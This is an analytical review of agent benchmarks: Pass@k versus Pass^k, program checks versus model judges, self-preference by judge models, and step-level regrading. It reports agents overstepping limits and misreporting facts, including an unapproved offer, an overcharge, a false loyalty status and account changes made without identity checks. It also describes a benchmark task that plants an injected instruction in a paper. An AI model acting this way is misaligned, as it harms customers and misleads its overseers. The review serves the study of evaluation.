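Pass@*k* makes sense when someone can easily check several attempts and throw away the bad ones, as a programmer with good tests can. It is a poor measure for work that takes effect immediately. In 16 of the 32 tasks that Astra solved inconsistently, at least one failing run did something the task prohibited. In one example, the agent made an advertiser an unapproved offer, which a successful second attempt would not take back.

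The choice between the two figures can change which model looks best. On Claw-Eval's general and conversational tasks combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for first place with a Pass@3 of 82.9%, but Sonnet's Pass^3 was 67.8% and Gemini's was 57.8%. That would be a good reason to prefer Sonnet for an agent left unattended.

Newer models have improved on both measures, but not always equally.

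| Claw-Eval, general tasks | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |

The newer Claude and GPT models can do many more of the tasks at least once, but the number they can do every time has grown much less. Someone who saw only Pass@3 would overestimate how much more work these models can do without supervision.

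Both figures also depend on *k*. More runs give an agent more chances to succeed once and more chances to fail once, so Pass@*k* can only rise and Pass^*k* can only fall. The 20-run results from ThinkingBox, for example, can't be compared with three-run results from another benchmark, even if the tasks are equally hard.

Ye and colleagues used both measures to study what happens when an agent's tools become unreliable. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 Turbo on the general tasks and made each call to a simulated service go wrong with a probability of 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Of the calls that went wrong, 70% returned an error, for either too many requests or a server fault, and 30% were delayed by two to four seconds. At the highest setting, about 42% of all calls returned an error, so trying again would often have worked.

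Pass@3 stayed nearly flat as the failure rate rose from 0% to 60%, while Pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Opus held up best, with a Pass^3 of 56.5% at a 60% failure rate, down from 70.8% at 0%. Gemini's Pass^3 fell nearly twice as much as GLM-5 Turbo's, although the two scores started within about a point of each other. Additional models lost an average of 3.1 points of Pass@3 and 9.3 points of Pass^3.

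Ye and colleagues conclude that tool failures mainly reduce an agent's consistency and leave its peak ability largely intact. Part of this pattern follows from how the metrics are calculated. If an agent's chance of passing a task in one run falls from 90% to 80%, its Pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, but its Pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. Anything that made agents somewhat worse at tasks they usually pass would have a similar effect, so the results don't show that tool failures are especially harmful to consistency.

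The scoring formula may have added to the drop. Once the testers cause errors, robustness is no longer automatically 1. If an agent recovers from failures in only one of two types of tool, its robustness is 0.5 and it needs a completion of 0.8125 to pass, up from 0.6875. If it recovers from neither, it needs 0.9375. An agent could therefore complete as much of the task as before, perhaps by finding the information elsewhere, but fail because it never got one tool to respond.

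The experiment still gives a company with unreliable systems good reason to expect agents to be less dependable than the main leaderboard suggests. Reporting completion separately at each failure rate would show how much of the drop came from agents doing worse work and how much came from the stricter standard.

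## Program checks and model judges

A scoring rule only combines verdicts, so a benchmark also needs a reliable way to reach them. In the Harlow job, a few lines of code can confirm that the calendar has an entry for Thursday at 10 a.m. and that the agent never opened the payroll files. Code can't easily check whether the memo gives good reasons for offering a discount, so a person or a model judge has to assess that. Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live both mix the two methods, which make different kinds of mistakes.

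### Dividing the work

Claw-Eval-Live (Li et al.) grades with program checks first and uses a model judge only for what those checks can't cover. The judge's share of the grading depends on the type of task.

| Type of task | What programs check | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, such as reconciling accounts or reviewing HR records | Which tools the agent used, whether its names and figures are right, and whether it made the required changes | Qualities of the report, such as completeness and organization |
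| Operations, such as scheduling a meeting or sorting tickets | Mostly whether the right changes reached the services | Tone, organization and the quality of any summary |
| Repairs to files and programs | File contents, settings, command output and whether services run | Nothing |

Claw-Eval-Live uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. The judge receives the task, the trajectory, a structured summary of the agent's actions and the written criteria. Under the benchmark's usual weights, the judge's scores account for at most about a third of a task's marks.

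A criterion suits code when its author can state in advance exactly what would satisfy it. Some criteria only partly meet this condition. A program could search the Harlow memo for the overdue invoice's number, but it would also accept a memo that describes the invoice as paid. A model judge can grade such criteria more reliably if their authors break them into small questions with known answers. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent watches a video and draws a floor plan. The judge checks the drawing against a list of nine objects and ten relative positions, and counts an object only if it is present, correctly labeled and in the right quantity. In a published example, the agent got eight objects and four positions right, which anyone can verify by looking at the plan.

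Program checks are also repeatable. Flynt points out that the same rules applied to the same record always give the same score, so if the score changes between two versions of an agent, the developer knows that the agent's behavior changed. A model judge may give a different score even when the behavior is the same.

### The 44% result

For Claw-Eval's most quoted result, Ye and colleagues graded more than 2,000 runs by five models in two ways. They used their full system, which combines program checks with model judges, and a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which graded each run in one call. The full system found 27 safety violations and 118 robustness failures, in which the agent did not recover from a tool error. The single judge missed 12 of the safety violations (44%) and 15 of the robustness failures (13%).

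The single judge that missed 44% of safety violations received the whole conversation, including every tool call, along with the grader's source code. It lacked only the services' audit logs and the snapshots of the end state. Although Ye and colleagues call this judge "trajectory-opaque", its miss rate doesn't apply to grading based on the final response alone. A judge that saw only the final response would probably have missed more, but the experiment didn't test one.

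In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues gave the judge the complete audit logs as well.

| What the judge received | Safety violations missed, of 27 | Robustness failures missed, of 118 | False alarms on 50 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grader code | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Transcript, grader code and audit logs | 12 | 16 | 2 |

The judge missed the same 12 violations both times, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain them. The full system did better because it checked the rules with a program. The program compares every email recipient with the ones the task allows, as reliably on the fiftieth call as on the first. The judge had to apply the same rule by reading a long text, and it sometimes excused what the agent had done. In some of the missed cases, the agent took an irreversible step before getting confirmation or acted on an ambiguous request without resolving it. Both are easy to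 excuse when the rest of the work looks sensible. The judge caught more of the robustness failures, probably because a failed call usually leaves an error code in the conversation.

Ye and colleagues later added runs by nine more models. Across all 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 38.5%, with a 95% interval of 29.4% to 48.5%. It missed 18.5% of robustness failures. The interval treats the violations as independent, but the original 12 misses came from only six families of tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

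These figures come from one inexpensive model answering in a single call. A judge that could execute code might have closed most of the gap by running the rules it was given, which would remove the need to choose between a judge and a program. The result is still good evidence against asking a judge to apply a rule without running it when the rule already exists as code.

### What human reviewers found

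The full system's rules define what counts as a violation in this comparison, so the full system can't miss one. To check whether the rules were right, Ye and colleagues asked two doctoral students in computer science to review all 27 disputed cases, mixed with 100 cases on which the graders agreed. The reviewers had the transcripts, logs, snapshots and output files, and didn't know which grader had flagged what.

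| Cases | Number | Reviewers agreed with the full system | Reviewers agreed with the single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed safety violations | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Disputed robustness failures | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Both graders found a problem | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Neither grader found a problem | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The reviewers sided with the program on every safety dispute, which is strong support for the rules. (One robustness case matches neither grader, which is odd for a yes-or-no question, and Ye and colleagues don't explain it.)

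The last row shows that reviewers saw a problem in two of the 50 runs that both graders had passed. Such cases are not counted in the 27 violations or the 118 failures. If the same 4% applied to all 2,000 runs, there would be about 80 more of them. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%), and these runs may not be typical because Ye and colleagues matched them to the disputed ones. Still, the 44% is a share of only the violations that the full system found, so the true miss rate of either grader is unknown.

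The judges inside the full system look much better. On 300 randomly chosen criteria, they gave exactly the same score as human reviewers 95% of the time. This is compatible with the 44% because these judges have a much easier task. Each answers a narrow question, usually with a reference answer, while the single judge had to notice any violation anywhere in a run. The 95% would be more informative if Ye and colleagues had also reported how often always giving the most common score would match the reviewers.

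### Finding the faulty step

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to know where a run went wrong, but this is harder for judges to identify. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the KDD conference, tested 20 models as judges on 1,000 runs by five agents. People had labeled all 8,509 steps in those runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

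The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first mistake or correctly found that there was none. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 71.0% and 57.5% on the same two measures.

As a baseline for the step figures, a judge that called every step correct would be right about 63% of the time, based on the published mix of labels. More than half of the open models did worse. Human agreement is a rough upper limit. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen labels suggested by three models. When a separate group labeled 100 of the runs without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The best judge's accuracy is therefore close to human agreement on single steps, though not necessarily on finding the first mistake.

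The judges also tended to label steps correct. They often gave this label to neutral steps, such as a search that found nothing useful, even though the value of such a step depends on what the agent does next. In a benchmark, this leniency would favor the agents that make the most mistakes.

Imperfect step labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight attempts at each question from GAIA. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning picked a correct attempt for 56.6% of questions when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. These percentages fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain four questions. Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning turned off or minimal, gained one question.

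*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a cheaper tool that Huawei uses on its own agents. A program first marks suspicious tool outputs, using rules that a language model drafted from earlier runs. The program then shortens the run to 50,000 characters, keeping as much of the suspicious parts as it can, and a model judge reads the result in one call.

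The rules alone flagged only 25 of 44 failed runs in one test set and 9 of 29 in another. In one failure they missed, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of an order, and the agent cancelled everything. The cancellation tool worked, so there was no error message for a rule to detect. A model judge can catch the mistake by comparing the customer's request with the tool call.

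With GPT-5-mini as the judge, LiteTrajEval came within one step of 66.2% of the human-marked failures in the first set and 78.6% in the second. AgentRx, an earlier tool that makes several model calls per run, reached 40.2% and 51.8% with the same model, although Phan and colleagues ran it in its cheapest configuration. The scoring also favors a judge that names many steps, because one close guess is enough and extra guesses aren't penalized. In the garden hose run, people had marked step 33. LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx named only step 11. Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't show how often either tool would report a failure in a successful run.

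### How good the best results are

Two benchmarks from 2025 provide earlier baselines. AgentRewardBench tests a judge's verdict on a whole run, using 1,302 web-agent runs that experts reviewed for things such as success and side effects. TRAIL has 148 runs in which people marked the type and location of 841 errors. The best 2025 judge on TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for locating errors in research tasks and 23.8% in programming tasks, which have much longer runs.

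Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report the best current results on TRAIL in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work at Deepchecks, which built the system they tested. In this system, GPT-5.4 examines each model call and tool call separately, and other checks look at the run as a whole. The system scored 82.3% on the research tasks and 86.0% on the programming tasks. Dividing the run up clearly helps a lot. When GPT-5.4 read each run in one go, it scored 29.2% and 7.0%, and 22.6% of the programming runs were too long for it to read at all.

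The 86.0% is still less impressive than it sounds, because it is the share of flagged places that people had also marked, and errors the system missed don't lower it. Some of the human labels are also inconsistent. In one run, an agent kept sending a malformed request to scroll down a page. Annotators blamed the tool call at two steps and the model call that produced it at the next two, so a judge could diagnose the problem correctly every time and still be marked wrong.

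Scores are lower when a judge has to name one exact step. *FALAT* (2026) reaches 46.0% on algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averages 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same model with a plain prompt.

| Source | Best result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Madvil and colleagues | 82.3% and 86.0% | Flagged places that people had also marked |
| Phan and colleagues | 71.1% and 78.6% | Marked failures within one step of any step named, in runs where the judge found a problem |
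| Fan and colleagues | 65.8% | Runs in which the judge found the first wrong step, or rightly found none |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% and 29.1% | The exact faulty step |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | 34.1% | The exact critical step |

Much of the spread probably comes from the measures and the test sets, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

A method may score well at locating failures without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In most of their customer-service failures, the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes on the step where it gave up. By replaying the runs, they found that only 66 of 596 failures had a step that put the goal out of reach. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than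 chance. They recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best rule that doesn't read the run, which would take almost no extra work and should be standard.

Planted errors can also leave traces that make them easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that counts words in one step at a time. In 311 runs of a text game with planted errors, it found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. The classifier can't compare a step with anything before it, so it must have been detecting these traces. On another benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, the two methods tied overall.

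| Failures | Word-counting classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 is the better judge of real failures, but a company that tested only on planted errors would have chosen the word counter. For the same reason, the near-perfect scores on Mohammadi's planted refund faults may not predict how well a judge handles real failures.

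### Judges that are also contestants

A judge may prefer work by its own model family, perhaps because it shares that family's style or blind spots. In Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 is both the judge and the second-ranked model. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk and try to limit it by using the judge only for what programs can't check.

Ye and colleagues tested for such a bias in Claw-Eval's 38 consultations, where Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the result. They reran three agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, then again with GPT-5.4 in both. The table gives each agent's Pass^3.

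| User and judge | Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Opus came first under every judge, and its lead was no larger when it judged itself. This is some evidence against a bias toward Claude, though a 2.6-point lead is only one task out of 38. GPT-5.4 seems more likely to have favored itself, since it came last under the other two judges but second under its own judging, 13 points ahead of Gemini. Its score fell by 13 points from the original setting, while Opus's fell by 18 and Gemini's by 32.

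The swap can't show whether GPT-5.4 gave itself higher scores as the judge or performed better with itself as the user. Ye and colleagues changed both roles together because rescoring old conversations would leave the original user's influence in place. Rescoring would have that limit, but it would isolate the judge's effect, so it would be worth doing as well.

If GPT-5.4 favors itself as a judge, its second place on Claw-Eval-Live is in doubt. On the 87 tasks where a judge may be involved, GPT-5.4 passed only one more than GLM-5 and two more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Slightly lenient grading on one or two tasks near the pass mark could account for that lead. A rerun with a judge from another company would be a cheap way to check.

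Picking a judge that isn't a leading contender also helps. Gemini 3 Flash, which judges Claw-Eval's other tasks, is one of the 14 models tested, but it ranked well down on the general tasks, so any favoritism did not put it near the top. The swap is another reason to compare only scores from the same judge, since Gemini's scores ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which model played the user and judged.

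### When the program is wrong

A program check gives no warning when its rules leave out a condition that matters. Ye and colleagues had people audit 180 tasks that use a judge for at least part of the grade. Seven had criteria that left out something important for success, ten had criteria that didn't match the ability the task was meant to test, and five relied on evidence the grader didn't have. These rates are low for a benchmark of this size, but the authors had already reviewed each task and tried it on several models before the audit. A judge told to look for anything wrong could catch some of these omissions, though it is a poor substitute for the existing rules.

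Checks can also reject acceptable work. The human reviewers did not uphold two of the 15 disputed robustness failures, or three of the 50 problems that both graders had reported. Rules that require one route also fail agents that found another good one.

Literal matching can also be too strict. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent reviews a scanned paper that contains an instruction to recommend acceptance and repeat a certain phrase. A safety rule checks the agent's output for that phrase. An agent that obeyed the instruction should fail, but one that quoted the phrase to warn the editor might fail too, depending on how the rule is written. A model judge could easily tell the two apart.

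For serious rules, the two methods therefore work well in sequence. The program finds every match, and a judge or a person reviews the matches before the agent loses all its marks. The review takes little work because there are few matches. Ye and colleagues found only 96 safety violations in more than 6,000 runs.

### What grading costs

Phan and colleagues give the clearest figures on cost. They graded the same 73 failed runs with each tool.

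| Tool and judge model | Total cost | Cost per run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, GPT-5-mini | $2.46 | 3.4 cents | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| LiteTrajEval, GPT-5-mini | $0.42 | 0.6 cents | 31 minutes |
| LiteTrajEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.11 | 0.15 cents | Not reported |

Running the agent usually costs far more than judging it. One run of a general Claw-Eval task costs about 63 cents with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 cents with DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but a judge that costs 0.6 cents would add about 1% to the cost of the Opus run and 8% to the cost of the DeepSeek run. Even AgentRx would add only about 5% to the cost of running Opus. For most benchmarks, price is a weak reason to skip a judge, though it matters more to a company that grades every run of a cheap agent all day.

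Program checks cost almost nothing to run, but skilled people need time to write them. Claw-Eval has 2,159 criteria, about seven per task, and if a benchmark renews its tasks every quarter, its developers have to write new criteria each time.

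## How conclusions change when steps are graded

Grading the steps of a run can lower an agent's score, change the order of agents on a leaderboard, and show a developer what went wrong. The evidence is strongest for lower scores, because researchers who regraded successful runs and read the flagged ones by hand found real faults in nearly all of the flagged runs. The evidence that rankings change is much weaker. Step grades clearly help with diagnosis, but only one of the studies below tests whether acting on the grades makes an agent better.

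### Broken rules in successful runs

Cao and colleagues regraded runs on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. Agents built on GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 attempted every retail and airline task four times. GPT-5 then judged the full transcripts, using the company's policy and the benchmark's answer key.

A success lost its credit and counted as corrupt if the agent failed any of six conditions. The agent had to pass the four checks on policy, claims and data described earlier, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer the customer's questions.

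| Agent | Domain | Original success rate | Success rate after regrading | Share of successes with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Consistency fell even further. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a breach on only 24%. Kimi's rate fell from 31% to 4%, and Mistral's from 46% to 3%.

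Some of the breaches would have caused real trouble, as in these three runs, all of which had passed. A customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the Mistral agent charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The Kimi agent told another customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the record listed 11 p.m. The GPT-5 agent looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, received a record showing that she wasn't, and still called her one in its note to a human colleague.

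Others were small. In one, the Kimi agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. The gate treats that omission and the $209 charge alike, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on 124 (95%), which is good evidence that the breaches exist. This check doesn't measure how many breaches the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the lowest rate.

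### Faults in τ-bench itself

The same reading exposed problems with the benchmark. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The GPT-5 agent refused, found her a new flight for $186 and asked her to confirm. The customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking.

The run passed because the database hadn't changed. With one more turn, the agent would have booked the flight, as the customer had asked, and the run would have failed. The benchmark's written criteria forbid only cancelling or changing the original booking, but its database comparison penalizes any change.

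This quirk also let bad runs pass. The Mistral agent told a customer that moving three passengers to business class would cost $474 extra, and the customer accepted. At the listed fares, it would have cost about $1,920 extra, far over the customer's $1,000 limit. The conversation ended before the agent changed anything, so the database still matched and the run passed.

If the simulator had given the agent a final turn, the database comparison would probably have caught that run without anyone grading its steps. Some of the difference between the two success rates therefore comes from a faulty outcome test. Cao and colleagues say such cases are few, but benchmark developers should fix them first, because repairing a simulator costs less than running a judge on every transcript.

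### How much each violation matters

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher rate on τ²-bench. The authors' tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and check each run against it. For the airline domain, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect τ²-bench scores, 48 (83%) had at least one violation.

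Most of the violations were trivial. Across all 140 of Claude's runs, perfect or not, 449 of 723 violations (62%) occurred when the agent messaged the customer and called a tool at the same time. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't harm the customer if, for example, the agent says it is about to cancel a flight while cancelling it.

The published counts suggest that this one rule accounts for much of the 83%. The agent sent such messages in 128 of the 140 runs. Only 82 runs fell short of a perfect score, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have included one, and at most two of the 48 flagged runs can have been free of them. (The sentence that gives the 128 could also mean runs with any violation, in which case this calculation doesn't work.)

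Violations can be minor, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate flights, and it cancelled the right ones. AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. It flagged four messages that accompanied tool calls, remarks such as one that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again after cancelling them.

The last objection has some merit, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. But the requirement came from a plan that GPT-5 mini wrote for the task, so the agent was failing to follow a procedure it had never seen.

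Other violations matter more. Claude skipped checks like this one 30 times across its runs, and it did arithmetic itself 11 times instead of using the required calculator. Its sum in the published example was right, but a mistake in a refund could easily go unnoticed.

A simple count of violations could also lead a company to choose the wrong model. Claude sent text with a tool call 449 times, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times, and o4-mini never did. On rules about the order of actions, o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 and Claude 59.2. But o4-mini was the only one of the three that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which it did seven times. For any company that handles accounts, those seven violations are far more serious than Claude's 449 messages sent with tool calls.

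AgentPex gives some kinds of rule more weight than others, but it can penalize one mistake twice because the same instruction may end up in two lists of rules. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating mandatory rules from optional guidance when writing an agent's instructions. Benchmark authors could make the same distinction and report only the share of successes that broke a mandatory rule. That share would probably be well below 83% and much more useful.

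### Lucky fixes and wandering searches

Sahoo and colleagues looked for poor work in software tasks, rather than broken rules. They used AgentLens to compare each run with earlier successful ones. Of 1,136 runs whose fixes passed the tests, AgentLens classified 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122 (10.7%) as lucky.

| Type of lucky run | Number | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 42 | The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked |
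| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Short and untested | 19 | The agent edited the code and stopped without testing it |
| Valid alternative | 15 | The agent took a good route that the reference lacked |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent kept looking around long after it needed to |

These types call for different responses. An incomplete fix isn't really a success, and better tests would catch it without any step grading. A run with too much exploration costs more than it should, but its code may be good. In one such run, GPT-4.1 made a correct one-line fix, tested it at step 43, and then read files for 57 more steps, using 2.6 million tokens in all.

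The 10.7% also depends on a cutoff. AgentLens calls a passing run lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100. Sahoo and colleagues took that number from a pilot study, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones, and applied it to a slightly different score. A lucky run is therefore roughly a passing run that scores like a failing one. Leaving out the 15 valid alternatives lowers the rate to 9.4%.

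Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, apply a similar idea to 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and law. A model judge marks every turn of a run:

turn score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

The first factor measures whether the agent was pursuing the right goal, so an irrelevant turn scores little or nothing. The process score is the average over all turns. A run passes only if its process score is at least 0.60 and its task score is at least 0.75. The task score uses the same formula as Claw-Eval's. One run with a perfect task score had a process score of 0.38 because the agent made irrelevant searches from turn 5 to turn 12 before it found the answer.

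Wu and colleagues write that their double threshold "filters 21.2% of lucky passes". Taken literally, this means most lucky passes get through. They may instead mean that 21.2% of successes had low process scores.

Either figure would be sensitive to the threshold. On the 229 tasks without images or video, 18 of the 20 models had an average process score within 0.07 of the 0.60 pass mark, and 12 were below it. Moving the mark slightly would therefore reclassify many runs.

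### Why the rates can't be pooled

| Study | Agents | Successes examined | What counts against a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Large 3 | Retail and airline runs on τ-bench | A breach of any of six conditions, judged by GPT-5 | 27–78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 perfect runs on τ²-bench | A breach of any extracted rule, judged by GPT-5 mini | 83% |
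| Sahoo and colleagues | Eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,136 software fixes | A low score for the quality of the work, calculated by a program | 0.5–23.2% by model, 10.7% overall |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they count different kinds of fault. A disorderly search through a code base and a false statement about a refund have no common unit. The 44% from Claw-Eval also has a different denominator, since it is the share of safety violations that a single judge missed, while the other rates are shares of successful runs.

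Even the two customer-service rates aren't comparable, because the chance of at least one violation rises with the number of rules an agent could break. If an agent had a 2% chance of breaking each rule in a run, independently of the others, it would break at least one of six rules in about 11% of runs, and at least one of the 104 rules that AgentPex extracted for the airline in about 88%. The real contrast is less extreme, since Cao and colleagues' six conditions each cover many possible mistakes, but a higher rate from a longer list of rules doesn't by itself show that an agent behaves worse.

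The results also depend on which runs are chosen. Sharma and colleagues picked runs so that about 35% would be successes. Sahoo and colleagues could score only tasks with at least five successful runs, which leaves out the hardest tasks.

Differences in how runs are recorded can also affect the rates. *OpenClawBench* (2026) compares task outcomes with evidence of faulty steps in 31,264 runs of the OpenClaw agent, which used six models on tasks from BFCL, a test of function calling. The models' logs differed in layout and detail, so the researchers converted them to one format before labeling the steps. Otherwise, a model with longer logs might have seemed to make more mistakes because its logs contained more to flag.

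A fair comparison would apply the same rules and judge to several agents' runs on the same tasks. Each study does this internally, so differences between agents within a study are more informative than the overall rates.

### Whether the rankings change

Cao and colleagues found that regrading reversed only one of six comparisons between models. In retail, Mistral originally beat Kimi by 68% to 61%, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% after regrading. The airline order stayed the same, and GPT-5 came first throughout. The change between Mistral and Kimi is substantial, and GPT-5's possible leniency toward itself can't explain it, since neither of them is GPT-5.

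Sahoo and colleagues report more movement in the rankings. When they ranked eight models by the average quality score of their successful runs, some moved by as many as five places. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the effect of no longer counting lucky runs as successes.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of successful runs (rank) | Lucky share of successes | Pass rate without lucky runs |
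|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 (2nd) | 0.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 (1st) | 1.0% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 (6th) | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 (7th) | 19.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 (8th) | 23.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 (5th) | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 (4th) | 7.6% | 39.6% |
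| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 (3rd) | 4.1% | 33.5% |

The quality ranking reverses 13 of the 28 pairs of models. Removing the lucky runs reverses only one, putting Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex by less than a point. The quality ranking reverses more pairs because it leaves out failures. GPT-4o ranks third on quality even though it fails almost two-thirds of the time.

GPT-4o's high rank doesn't seem to come from solving only easy tasks, since the models ranked in the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight solved at least once. GPT-4o works tidily on the tasks it does solve, which is useful for collecting good training examples, but the last column matters more for choosing an agent to fix bugs.

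Grading steps changes the gaps between models more than their ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 10.6 points on pass rate and by 24.7 points when lucky runs are excluded. If runs are correctly labeled as lucky, a company that saw only the pass rates would underestimate how much performance it loses by choosing the lower-ranked model.

ClawTrack covers more models and gives less reason to expect that grading steps will change their rankings. For individual runs, process and task scores have a correlation of 0.466, so either one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. But the published averages of the two scores rank 20 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.93. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro moves the most, from eighth on task score to thirteenth on process score.

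One would expect this pattern if much of the disagreement between the two scores is specific to individual runs. A good agent sometimes succeeds with messy work, and a poor one sometimes works carefully and fails, but these cases mostly cancel out over hundreds of runs. Step grading may then add little to a leaderboard, even if it changes the scores of individual runs a lot.

Claude Opus 4.8 is ClawTrack's judge, helped write its criteria, and has the highest average process score of the 20 models. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is only 0.01, so a slight bias could decide first place. Wu and colleagues had four models regrade the same runs, and the scores agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.81. That supports the broad ranking, though each judge could still score its own runs slightly too high.

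AgentPex provides little evidence on whether grading steps changes how agents rank. Of its three agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate and the lowest process score. But Sharma and colleagues chose the runs to balance successes and failures, and Claude had only four more successes than either of the others.

### The low scores on Claw-Eval-Live

Claw-Eval-Live checks records and tool calls as well as reports, and pass rates on some of its office tasks are very low. No model passed more than two of the nine HR tasks (22.2%), several passed none, and no model passed any task in the management family. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what agents "can say" and what they "can do". They report that on tasks such as onboarding a new employee, agents often write polished but generic text that omits details about the employee or isn't supported by the necessary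 tool calls.

Li and colleagues don't report grading the same runs on the final response alone, so they haven't shown that such grading would have passed them. Their explanation suggests that the two methods' results might differ only modestly. If a report leaves out the employee's details, a grader with an answer key can see that from the report alone. Correct facts and figures also typically carry at least twice as many marks as retrieving the right data. Only the missing tool calls strictly require a record of the steps to detect.

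Strict grading may explain some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 of the 105 tasks and had an average score of 83.6 out of 100. Even if all 70 passes earned full marks, the 35 failures would have to average at least 51. The same calculation gives at least 49 for GPT-5.4 and at least 47 for Doubao Seed 2.0, the lowest-ranked model. So these agents typically did a good part of the work on tasks they failed, but got no credit for it in the headline pass rate because they scored below the pass mark of 80.

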